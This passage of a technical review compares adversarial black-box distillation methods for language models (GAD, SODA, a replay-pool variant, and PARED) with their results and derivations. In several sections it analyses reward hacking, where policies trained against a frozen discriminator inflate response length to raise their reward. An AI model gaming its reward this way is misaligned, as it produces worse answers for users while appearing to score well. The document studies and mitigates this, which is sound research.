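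This experiment is good evidence that a frozen source-labelled discriminator can fail quickly, but it only compares updating the discriminator at every step with never updating it. Since the hacking took about 300 steps to appear, an update every 50 or 100 steps might have been enough to stop it, with less computation. The KL penalty in GAD is also so weak that it would barely slow a policy exploiting a frozen reward. Ye and colleagues do not report a frozen run with a stronger penalty, which might have delayed or prevented the hacking.

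The frozen discriminator trained for two epochs to recognise a single fixed policy, while the online one trained alongside a changing policy from the start. This difference may explain some of the frozen discriminator's narrowness. Training it on responses from several stages of SFT would have tested this without any online updates.

*Distillation without the dark* (2026), a small replication by the AI infrastructure company Baseten, also found no growth in length. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 GPT-5.2 responses, with 2,400 adversarial steps. However, during warmup it limited sampled responses to just above the length of the longest teacher response in the batch, to stop the policy from gaining by padding. During the adversarial stage it also updated only the discriminator's final layer. The replication shows that a GAD-like run can stay stable for longer than the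 original run, but because of these two choices it does not show that online retraining alone was responsible.

### Distillation without a discriminator

Developers can also avoid a hackable reward by not using reinforcement learning. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO on fixed pairs, with the teacher's response as the positive and a response the original model generated before any training as the negative. After an SFT warmup, the policy trains on these pairs for one epoch, without a discriminator or new samples.

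SODA equalled or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 tests on four policies, by 0.9 points on average. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, SODA took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 40 for GAD, and used 36.6 GB of memory per GPU instead of 50.4 GB. The scores are not perfectly comparable. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's results from the original paper, where the policies sampled their test answers at a temperature of 0.8. SODA's policies always chose the most probable next token, which may have helped them. SODA's warmup also lasted three epochs instead of one.

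Chen and colleagues found that resampling negatives from the policy during training made SODA worse. With Qwen2.5-3B on LMSYS prompts, SODA scored 49.2 with the original model's responses as negatives, 48.5 with negatives resampled at step 100, and 47.8 with negatives resampled at step 200. They argue that the policy's later responses are closer in quality to the teacher's, so treating them as bad examples gives a weaker and less reliable signal.

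This is consistent with the frozen-discriminator result. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy cannot search for new ones that a faulty reward overrates. In GAD, the policy does search at every step, so the discriminator must be retrained as the policy changes. SODA's results instead raise doubts about whether the search is worthwhile when the teacher is much stronger than the policy. Chen and colleagues expect their method to work less well for large policies, whose original responses may sometimes be as good as the teacher's.

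The source of the negatives still mattered, because a policy learns more from its own typical mistakes than from mistakes it would not make. SODA's score for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 49.2 to 48.0 when the negatives came from a different model family, and to 47.7 when they were deliberately poor responses from GPT-4o-mini.

### Balancing the policy and the discriminator

A GAD discriminator has to distinguish the teacher's responses from the policy's, and also better from worse among the policy's own responses. If it is too weak, its scores are mostly noise. A discriminator that separates the two sources too easily can give all eight of the policy's responses similarly low scores, which leaves GRPO little difference to learn from. Ye and colleagues tested three design choices that affect this balance.

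| Policy | Version | LMSYS | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| | No policy warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| | No discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| | 14B discriminator instead of 7B | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| | SFT only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| | Cross-entropy instead of Bradley–Terry loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| | 7B discriminator instead of 3B | 47.8 | 46.9 |
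| | SFT only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

The SFT warmup removes the most obvious differences between the policy and the teacher before adversarial training. Without it, the policy starts so far from the teacher that the discriminator can immediately tell their responses apart. It can do so using many features, most of which are little help in judging which of the policy's responses is best.

Leaving out the discriminator's warmup did more damage, and the policy ended up worse than with SFT alone. The scalar head is new, so an untrained discriminator's first scores are close to arbitrary, but GRPO still turns them into full-sized updates. In Baseten's training curves, the discriminator scored the policy's responses above the teacher's on average at the start of warmup, and this reversed only after some training. The GAD result also fits Orsini and colleagues' finding on robots that pretraining the policy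 helps little when the discriminator is still untrained.

Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy removed most of GAD's advantage over SFT. Ye and colleagues attribute this to less stable discriminator training. One likely cause is that cross-entropy fixes the zero point of the scores. If a prompt asks for the capital of France and both models answer "Paris", cross-entropy pushes both scores towards zero. This does not help the policy, because GRPO ignores the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

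**Discriminator size.** A larger discriminator did not help. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter discriminator eliminated most of GAD's advantage over SFT on LMSYS. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, doubling the discriminator's size lowered the score by only 0.3 points, which may be chance. In OpenAI's overoptimisation experiments, by contrast, larger reward models were consistently better. Those models were trained on quality labels, so greater capacity helped them judge quality. A larger model trained on source labels may instead use its capacity to detect stylistic traces of the teacher that are unrelated to quality.

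Cui and colleagues found another source of imbalance in the loss, which compares each policy response only with the teacher's. They prove that, for a given average score among the policy's responses, the loss is lowest when those responses all score the same. If the teacher's response scores 2 and two policy responses both score 0, for example, the average loss is 0.13. If the policy responses score 1 and −1 instead, the loss rises to 0.18, although these scores are far more useful to GRPO.

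The discriminator can still learn to rank the policy's responses, because some resemble the teacher's more than others, but the loss does not directly reward it for spreading out their scores. In a GAD run with the 3-billion-parameter policy, about 8.5% of groups had almost flat scores, meaning their spread was less than 15% of the spread across all scores at the same step. This proportion barely changed during training. For a smaller Llama policy, doubling the number of responses per prompt only reduced it from 8.0% to 6.8%.

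Cui and colleagues added a term to GAD's discriminator loss that spreads each group's scores into a rough bell curve, and they enlarged the biggest score differences before GRPO computed its advantages. With these changes, the 3-billion-parameter policy's LMSYS score, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48.4 to 50.2, while training time increased by about 0.1%. This suggests that part of the sensitivity to warmup and size comes from how GAD turns scores into updates, and that developers can reduce it without enlarging the discriminator.

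### Did GAD avoid reward hacking?

Ye and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking with online retraining, but their method of choosing checkpoints weakens this claim. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and, for each experiment, reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose response length was "within an acceptable range", which they do not define. A run could therefore have drifted towards very long answers at some point without affecting the published scores. Using GPT-4o both to choose among up to 48 checkpoints and to supply the final score can also inflate the result, although they applied the same rule to the SFT models.

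Even the selected GAD policies wrote longer answers than the teacher. On the LMSYS test prompts, GPT-5-Chat averaged 329 tokens:

| Policy | Original model | SFT | GAD | GAD compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 | +33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 | +26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 | +33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 | +13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 | +20% |

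Ye and colleagues say that GAD keeps the original model's typical response length while adopting the teacher's style. The length claim fits the results on some test sets, such as Dolly, where the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 220 tokens before GAD and 225 after. On LMSYS, however, every policy trained with GAD wrote longer responses than both its original version and its teacher.

The discriminator should easily detect and penalise such a difference in length, so its persistence suggests that the policy never came close to matching the teacher's distribution. In *Persistent Negatives*' rerun of GAD, the discriminator still identified the teacher's response in 89% of pairs on average. Retraining at every step kept the length from growing uncontrollably, but did not bring it down to the teacher's level.

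The extra length may also have raised the scores. GPT-4o's instructions included "level of detail" as a factor to consider, which tends to favour longer answers, and Ye and colleagues do not report a score adjusted for length. The 14-billion-parameter GAD policy scored above its teacher on all four test sets, whereas perfect imitation would only have matched it. The policy may have improved on some of the teacher's answers, or GPT-4o may have rewarded the additional detail.

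However, length cannot account for all of GAD's potential gain. Cui and colleagues' modified version of the 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 328 tokens, almost exactly the teacher's length, and still scored higher than ordinary GAD, which averaged 438. They describe the original method's longer responses as "strong length inflation". Their result shows that training with an online discriminator can improve answers without the added length.

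Human annotators preferred GAD's answers, so the longer responses were not simply padding. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Ye and colleagues draw. Online retraining prevented the severe hacking that occurred with a frozen discriminator, but a milder drift toward longer responses remained.

### Imitating a teacher and satisfying people

GAD's source labels don't directly show what people prefer, so a student that imitates the teacher well may still not satisfy them. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, ranked ninth on a leaderboard of users' preferences when Ye and colleagues wrote their paper. Even a perfect imitation would therefore fall short of the answers users liked best.

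A policy can also become more like its teacher in conversation while losing skill elsewhere. Only 3.4% of the LMSYS training prompts involve mathematics. Cui and colleagues found that the share of Math500 benchmark problems solved by a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 46.4% to 39.8% after SFT, but only to 44.0% after GAD.

Training on mathematics did not solve the problem. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on about 17,000 competition problems, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. They compared GAD with a method that asks the teacher to score each of the policy's responses directly. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the results were:

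| | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 24.2% | 70.4% |
| GAD | 27.5% | 70.7% |
| Teacher scores each response | 62.5% | 72.5% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that, without extended reasoning, the policy's solutions were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator easily told them apart and gave little indication of which of the policy's solutions were better. Warmup should reduce this imbalance. The teacher's own scores did indicate which solutions were better, because they measured quality regardless of which model had written the solution. But they required querying the teacher for every response the policy wrote, whereas GAD can collect the teacher's answers once and reuse them throughout training.

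## Keeping old outputs in the discriminator's training data

GAD uses each of the policy's responses for one discriminator update and then discards it. The discriminator therefore always trains on the current policy's responses, but it can forget mistakes that the policy has stopped making and could make again. The optimal score for a response also changes with every policy update, because it depends on how often the policy produces that response. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta AI address both problems by mixing recent responses back into the discriminator's training data. Their study also replicates ordinary GAD, which they compare with their method.

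### Forgetting in image generators

The idea comes from image generation. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs. They argued that a discriminator trained only on the latest images loses the ability to detect earlier visual flaws, which the generator can then reintroduce. To prevent this, they filled half of each discriminator batch with images from a buffer of earlier outputs. These older images are still fakes, so their labels stay correct.

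*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows the forgetting in a small experiment. The real data formed eight clusters in a ring, and the generator had collapsed onto one of them. Once the discriminator learned to reject that cluster, the generator moved on to another. It continued around the ring until it returned to the first cluster, which the discriminator no longer associated with generated data.

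Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, conclude that catastrophic forgetting can stop training from converging, and that the forgetting depends on how much the generator's output changes over time. Forgetting should therefore be less of a problem for a language model that takes small steps after an SFT warmup than for an image generator trained from scratch.

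Liang and colleagues point out that a buffer of old outputs halves the number of current samples in each batch. They instead penalised changes to the discriminator weights that mattered most for recognising earlier outputs, and let this penalty fade with time so that the poor discriminator from the start of training could not constrain all the later ones. For language models, the buffer is the more common choice. Both VARL and RARO use one. VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), combines a discriminator with a correctness check, while RARO's discriminator generates reasoning before its judgement.

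### A pool of recent comparisons

Ma and colleagues keep a replay pool of 4,096 comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier policy response to it. Training follows GAD, except that half of the 256 comparisons in each discriminator batch are random draws from the pool. The updated discriminator then scores only the new responses, so the policy never trains on old ones. After each step, the new comparisons replace the oldest ones in the pool.

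Old comparisons replace new ones in the batch, so the discriminator does no more training than in GAD. They also stop it from lowering its loss by fitting only the latest responses. If its average loss over an equal mix of old and new comparisons is 0.1, its average loss on the old ones can be at most 0.2.

However, the Meta pool covers only the last 16 steps, in a run with 748 adversarial steps, so it no longer contains examples of a mistake the policy stopped making 50 steps ago. The Apple buffer replaced images at random, so a few could remain for much longer. The Meta pool mainly smooths out recent changes in the policy and gives little direct protection against a mistake that returns after hundreds of steps.

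### How the pool changes the reward

The proof that GAD's optimal score is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant looks at two responses at a time. For a given prompt, let τᵢ be the probability that the teacher writes response i, qᵢ the probability that the negative is response i, and rᵢ the score of that response. A comparison between responses i and j can arise in two ways. Either the teacher wrote i and the negative is j, with probability τᵢqⱼ, or the reverse, with probability τⱼqᵢ. If d = rᵢ − rⱼ, these two cases contribute

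−τᵢqⱼ log σ(d) − τⱼqᵢ log σ(−d)

to the average loss. This expression is convex in d, so it has its minimum where its derivative is zero, at e^d = τᵢqⱼ / (τⱼqᵢ). Taking logarithms gives

rᵢ − rⱼ = log(τᵢ/qᵢ) − log(τⱼ/qⱼ).

The scores rᵢ = log(τᵢ/qᵢ) + c satisfy this equation for every pair at once, so they minimise the whole loss. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, each of which both sources can produce, and a discriminator that can give any response any score.

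The proof does not require the negatives to come from the current policy. With the pool, q is an equal mixture of the current policy and its recent past, which changes the reward the discriminator learns.

Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the current policy writes it 20% of the time. If all the negatives come from the current policy, the optimal scores are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for B, a gap of 2.77. If half come from a pool of old outputs with equal numbers of A and B, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B. The scores become log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83 and log(0.2/0.65) = −1.18, a gap of 2.01. A still gets the higher reward, but the reward depends less on the policy's latest output.

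Under GRPO, this change would have no effect. If two of a group's eight responses are A and six are B, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 whether the gap between their scores is 2.77 or 2.01. The pool affects the policy only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, and relative spacing can change only if the group contains at least three kinds of response.

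The researchers also describe a policy that can give a correct answer, a made-up answer or an unhelpful refusal, and that suddenly shifts from made-up answers to refusals. The following percentages are illustrative:

| | Correct | Made-up | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Current policy | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| Pool | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Equal mixture of policy and pool | 60% | 20% | 20% |
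| Optimal score, new negatives only | 0.41 | 0.92 | −2.03 |
| Optimal score, with the pool | 0.41 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

If the discriminator trains only on new negatives, made-up answers get the highest score, because the policy now gives them less often than the teacher does. The policy is then rewarded for returning to them. Keeping old outputs in the pool makes the discriminator penalise both kinds of bad answer, so the policy can gain only by giving more correct answers.

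### When old negatives mislead

Ma and colleagues state a condition under which the pool makes the reward more accurate. They take the density ratio between the teacher and the *current* policy as the ideal reward, and assume that a discriminator trained on new negatives gets this right on average, with some random error. A pool introduces a systematic error, or bias, because it includes responses from earlier policies. It helps if

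(bias)² < variance without the pool − variance with the pool.

In the two-response example, the ideal gap is 2.77, so the pool's gap of 2.01 is too small by 0.77. The squared bias, weighted by how often the current policy writes each response, is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.77², or about 0.09. The pool must reduce the variance by more than that to be worthwhile. Ma and colleagues assume such a reduction instead of measuring it. It is plausible if successive batches of new responses differ a lot, but having more data does not guarantee it, since each update still uses 256 comparisons.

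The bias becomes serious when the pool is stale. Consider again the experts who write style A 60% of the time, and a policy that starts at 90%. Suppose half of the negatives always come from that initial policy. The discriminator can no longer separate the two sources once the *mixture* of negatives reaches 60% A, and this happens when the current policy writes A only 30% of the time:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%.

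The policy overshoots the experts' rate to offset its old outputs. A pool that covers only the last 16 steps avoids this because, if the policy stops changing, the pool soon matches it and the target returns to 60%.

Adversarial imitation on robots faces the same problem. Kostrikov and colleagues trained both the policy and the discriminator on stored experience, which greatly reduced the amount of practice needed in the simulator. Their discriminator therefore compared the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far. In principle, they could have corrected for this by weighting each stored action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability in the stored experience. They found these probabilities hard to estimate, so they left the weights out, and still got good results. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) warns that imitation without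 the weights has no guarantee of success, especially when the stored experience differs greatly from what the current policy would produce.

Language models make half of this correction easy because they provide the probability of any response. But the weights would vary widely for long text. If each token in a 300-token response has become 1% less probable since the policy wrote it, the response's weight falls to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

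Old negatives do less harm in SODA, the DPO method that worked best with responses from the untrained model. Chen and colleagues argue that an old negative gradually loses its influence on DPO as the policy moves away from it. A discriminator with old negatives, however, keeps rewarding the policy for moving further away from them.

The best pool size therefore depends on how fast the policy changes. A larger pool keeps more past mistakes but adds more bias. Ma and colleagues experimented with favouring comparisons that were recent or that were difficult for the discriminator, but they report no results for these variants or for other pool sizes.

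### Results

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies and the GPT-5-Chat responses that Ye and colleagues had released with GAD. For each policy, the researchers trained GAD and the pool version with three random seeds, and each pair of runs started from the same warmup. Three language models then judged the policies' answers on the LMSYS, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna prompts. The scores below are averages over the four sets, with 50 meaning parity with a reference answer:

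| Policy | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool raised the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. It beat GAD in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. These combinations provide less evidence than 24 separate experiments would, because the judges scored the same responses to the same prompts with the same instructions. Three seeds are also too few to estimate precisely how much the gain varies between runs. Ma and colleagues do not report response lengths, so some of the gain may come from longer answers, as it may have in the original GAD experiments.

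To see whether the pool steadied the discriminator, the researchers measured its accuracy on new comparisons just before each of the 748 updates:

| | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Updates with accuracy below 50% | 6 | 1 |

When accuracy falls below 50%, the discriminator scores the policy's response above the teacher's in most pairs, so its reward is a poor guide to what the teacher would write. This happened once with the pool and six times in GAD, where it still made up less than 1% of updates. The figures come from a single run of each method, and successive measurements within a run are not independent. Each discriminator also scored a different policy's responses, so the smoother curve could partly reflect a policy that changed more steadily.

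In a second test, both final discriminators scored the same responses, eight for each of 128 new prompts. Their rankings of the eight responses to a prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the two discriminators mostly agreed but would have trained a policy somewhat differently. Discriminators from two GAD runs with different seeds might disagree just as much, but Ma and colleagues do not provide that comparison. Neither test measures forgetting directly. A more direct test would check whether each discriminator still scored responses that its policy wrote hundreds of steps earlier below the teacher's.

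### GAD's advantage over SFT in replication

The same experiments also retest GAD's lead over SFT. Ye and colleagues had reported average leads of about 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the Meta runs, the Llama policy's lead was at least as large, at 1.1 to 2.4 points. The Qwen policy's lead was 1.9 points with Gemma as the judge, but only 0.5 and 0.1 with the two Qwen judges. The Qwen3.5 judge scored SFT higher on Dolly and Vicuna.

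All three judges evaluated the same answers, so the spread from 0.1 to 1.9 comes entirely from differences in their criteria. GAD's lead on the Qwen policy therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge. The adversarial stage was also about half as long as in the original experiments, which may have reduced the lead.

Cui and colleagues also found small leads for GAD in their own reruns, which used smaller policies and one adversarial epoch instead of two. GAD's average lead over SFT, as scored by Qwen2.5-72B, ranged from −0.1 points for a one-billion-parameter Llama policy to 0.7 for Qwen2.5-3B. When the teacher was Doubao-Seed-2.0, which writes longer responses and reasons before answering, GAD led by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the three policies they tested.

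GAD thus usually beats SFT, but often by less than a point. With the pool, it led SFT by at least 1.4 points for both policies and all three judges. For the Qwen policy, the pool contributed more to that lead than the rest of the adversarial training did, according to two of the judges' scores.

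## PARED: a small, readable discriminator retrained during training

The GAD discriminator is a language model that reads the whole response, so it is hard to tell which property of a response determined its score. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) instead reduce each response to eight numbers and train a logistic regression on them, a method they call PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Because the regression's weights are readable, the researchers could trace a case of reward hacking to a single feature and then compare two remedies, retraining the discriminator and removing the feature.

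### Eight features and a logistic regression

| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Rating from 1 to 10 by Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, divided by 10 |
| Harmlessness | A separate rating by the same model, divided by 10 |
| Five topic proportions | Estimates from a statistical model that groups words that tend to occur together |
| Length | Number of tokens divided by 2,048 |

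The discriminator also receives the square of each feature and the product of each pair, which makes 8 + 8 + 28 = 44 inputs. It computes a weighted sum of these, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid to get D, the probability that an expert wrote the response. It trains on source labels with the binary cross-entropy loss, and the policy's reward is log D.

The discriminator can detect only differences that appear in its features. Wiliński and colleagues show that it has nothing left to learn, and gives every response a D of 0.5, exactly when the experts and the policy have the same average on all 44 inputs. A factual error, for example, affects the reward only if it changes one of Gemma's ratings. Unlike Inverse-RLignment, PARED uses expert text as positives, but its features hide most of the experts' style from the discriminator.

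Two of PARED's features are judgements of quality, which GAD's discriminator never receives. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had already built a readable reward from such judgements in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They asked a language model to rate 13 properties of a response, such as factuality and readability, added the response's length as another feature, and fitted a logistic regression to preference pairs. In best-of-n tests, the resulting reward's scores stayed closer to a gold model's than an ordinary reward model's did. PARED replaces the preference pairs with source labels and can update the weights during training.

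### Demonstrations for two audiences

The main experiments use 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-5.1 answered each prompt twice, once for a general adult and once for a child of about 9 to 13, giving 4,000 demonstrations. Its instructions were to answer adults' risky questions with warnings where possible, but with children to refuse when in doubt and suggest talking to a trusted adult. A single policy serves both audiences, with a system prompt that identifies which one it is answering, but each audience has its own discriminator.

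The main policy is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 1,250 steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. It generates four responses to each prompt, or about 80,000 in total. Training starts from either the original Instruct model or a version already trained with SFT on the same demonstrations.

After a five-step warmup, the discriminator refits before scoring each new batch. Half of its training weight stays on the initial policy's responses and the demonstrations fitted with them. The other half goes to responses from the last 30 steps, with matching demonstrations, and a response's weight falls by 10% with each step of age. Refitting a regression this small takes little computation, and its loss has no local minima to get stuck in. This avoids having to balance two neural networks' learning rates, and Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from alternating the updates. Most of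 the added computation probably goes into the features, since Gemma must rate every response twice.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each policy's answers with the original Instruct model's on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The win rates below exclude ties, so 50% means parity with the Instruct model.

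### Choosing the best of sixteen responses

Wiliński and colleagues first tested the reward without training a policy. They trained discriminators to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. On held-out prompts, the AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. GPT-OSS-20B then wrote 16 responses to each test prompt, and Gemini compared the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random.

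The discriminator's choice won 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. The adult result is compatible with no benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.8% to 59.3%. This may be partly because GPT-OSS-20B's 16 responses were often similar. The discriminator had also learned to tell two models apart, which is a different task from ranking one model's responses. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.88 for the two audiences together in the original test. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the models rather than from the behaviour the instructions asked for.

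### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT and DPO

The researchers compared PARED with two other ways of improving the policy. DPO used GPT-5.1's demonstrations as the preferred responses and Qwen's saved responses as the dispreferred ones. "Direct reward" used GRPO to maximise the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without a discriminator.

| Starting point | Training | Qwen, adults | Qwen, children | Qwen, both | Gemma 3-4B, both |
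|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Instruct | DPO | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Instruct | Direct reward | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Instruct | PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT | DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT | Direct reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT | PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED worked best after SFT, raising the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%. When training started from the Instruct model, PARED did no better than the direct reward and worse than SFT. Its lead over DPO after SFT is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap, the two policies were never compared directly, and DPO trained on only 4,000 pairs.

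With only 500 demonstrations, SFT reached 57.9%. PARED reached 64.6% from the Instruct model and 65.5% after SFT, so it helped from either starting point.

The direct reward made the SFT version of Qwen worse, especially for children. This may be because the rating instructions allow a refusal at most 2 for helpfulness, even when the request is dangerous, but up to 10 for harmlessness. A refusal rated 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness averages 5.5, so it gets the same direct reward as a dangerous answer rated 10 and 1. The children's discriminator can separate the two by learning from the demonstrations that low helpfulness combined with high harmlessness is typical of an expert.

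The results on Gemma weaken this argument for learning the weights. The direct reward raised the SFT policy from 50.1% to 75.9%, while PARED reached 61.8%, with most of its gain in the children's responses. DPO was at a disadvantage on Gemma because its dispreferred responses came from Qwen, and SODA's experiments suggest that a policy learns less from negatives generated by another model family.

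The researchers also trained Qwen on 4,000 general prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. SFT reached 56.1%, while PARED reached 71.7% when it started from the Instruct model and 66.6% when it started from the SFT model. The best starting point for PARED changed with the data.

### Higher win rates without closer imitation

If PARED improves a policy by making it more like the experts, the distance between the policy's features and the experts' features should shrink. Wiliński and colleagues measured this distance with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which approaches zero when two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

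| Policy and data | From Instruct | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two audiences | 0.065 → 0.020 | 0.008 → 0.024 |
| Gemma, two audiences | 0.154 → 0.138 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.028 → 0.006 | 0.007 → 0.011 |

When training started from the Instruct model, Qwen moved much closer to the demonstrations. Gemma barely moved, which fits its win rate of 51.7%. When training started after SFT, all three policies moved away from the demonstrations while their win rates rose, so closer imitation of these eight features cannot explain PARED's best results.

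One possible cause is that half of the discriminator's training weight stays on the initial policy. Permanent old negatives can push a policy past the experts, as in the 60/40 example in the previous section. Another is that SFT had already lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.61, leaving little difference to learn, so GRPO may have been amplifying noise. The researchers did not test either explanation.

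### The length shortcut

To find out what retraining contributed, Wiliński and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze. The two runs after SFT ended very differently:

| | Frozen | Retrained online |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Final AUC, average of both audiences | 0.076 | 0.54 |
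| Win rate against Instruct | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the frozen run ended with responses almost three times as long. Its win rate also fell well below the 79.0% the policy had after SFT alone. In a direct comparison, the online policy beat the frozen one 84.2% of the time.

The frozen discriminator's weights show how this happened. For adults, length had a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75. A response of 574 tokens has a length feature of 0.28, and one of 1,480 tokens has 0.72. Lengthening the response therefore adds

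2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² − 0.28²) ≈ 2.3

to the discriminator's logit. If D was 0.5 before, it becomes about 0.91, and the reward rises from −0.69 to about −0.09. The products of length with other features change this figure. For a response that Gemma rates 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, they add another 0.4 or so, leaving the topics aside. The children's discriminator had positive weights on both length terms too, at 3.75 and 0.88.

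The weights on length could be positive even though the policy's responses were already slightly longer than the demonstrations. A regression weight describes the effect of one input when the others stay fixed, so a positive weight on length can offset negative weights on other features. This offsetting worked for the responses in the training data but failed once the policy changed length far more than the other features. Reading the weights is therefore most useful if the developer also calculates how the score changes when one feature moves well outside its usual range.

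Since log D cannot exceed zero, each extra token eventually adds less reward. This does little to limit length under GRPO, because the longest of four responses can still receive a large advantage. The KL penalty was also too weak to stop responses from growing longer.

The same shortcut appears with other kinds of reward model. The frozen discriminator that Ye and colleagues tested, which read full text, also led to very long responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking.

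However, the frozen discriminator caused no growth in length when training started from the Instruct model. That model differed from the experts in many ways, with an initial AUC of 0.83, so its discriminator was fitted to stronger evidence. After SFT the initial AUC was 0.52, and a discriminator fitted to such small differences is more likely to give one of them a misleading weight.

### AUC below 0.5 as a warning sign

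An AUC of 0.076 means that a random expert response scored higher than a random policy response only 7.6% of the time. If the policy had matched the experts, the AUC would have been 0.5 under any discriminator, because both sets of scores would have had the same distribution. An AUC this far below 0.5 shows that the policy has gone past the experts in the direction the discriminator rewards.

The earlier two-style example, whose frozen discriminator prefers B, shows the same pattern. The experts never outscore a policy that writes only B, and they tie with it 40% of the time, so the AUC is half of 40%, or 0.20.

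This check needs held-out demonstrations but no new human labels, so a developer can run it throughout training. A low value does not show whether the policy has become better or worse than the experts, because a policy can also outscore them by being more helpful. In the frozen run, the rising length and falling win rate showed that the policy had become worse.

A value near 0.5 is less informative, particularly with online retraining, because the discriminator keeps adapting to the policy. The online run ended at 0.54, but its response lengths had still moved away from the experts'. When both sets of responses are sorted by length and paired in order, the average difference in length grew from about 31 tokens to 154. The final responses were 22% longer than the demonstrations, similar to the excess in GAD. Retraining stopped the runaway growth but left a smaller drift.

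### Removing the feature or retraining the discriminator

The researchers then removed length from the discriminator's inputs and kept the other seven features:

| Starting point | Discriminator | With length | Without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| SFT | Retrained online | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Instruct | Frozen | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Instruct | Retrained online | 72.1% | 84.6% |

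After SFT, removing length from the frozen discriminator raised the win rate by 25.6 points, nearly as much as the 27.7 points gained by retraining with length included. With length removed, retraining added only 0.9 points, which may be due to chance. When training started from the Instruct model, removing length helped much more than retraining did.

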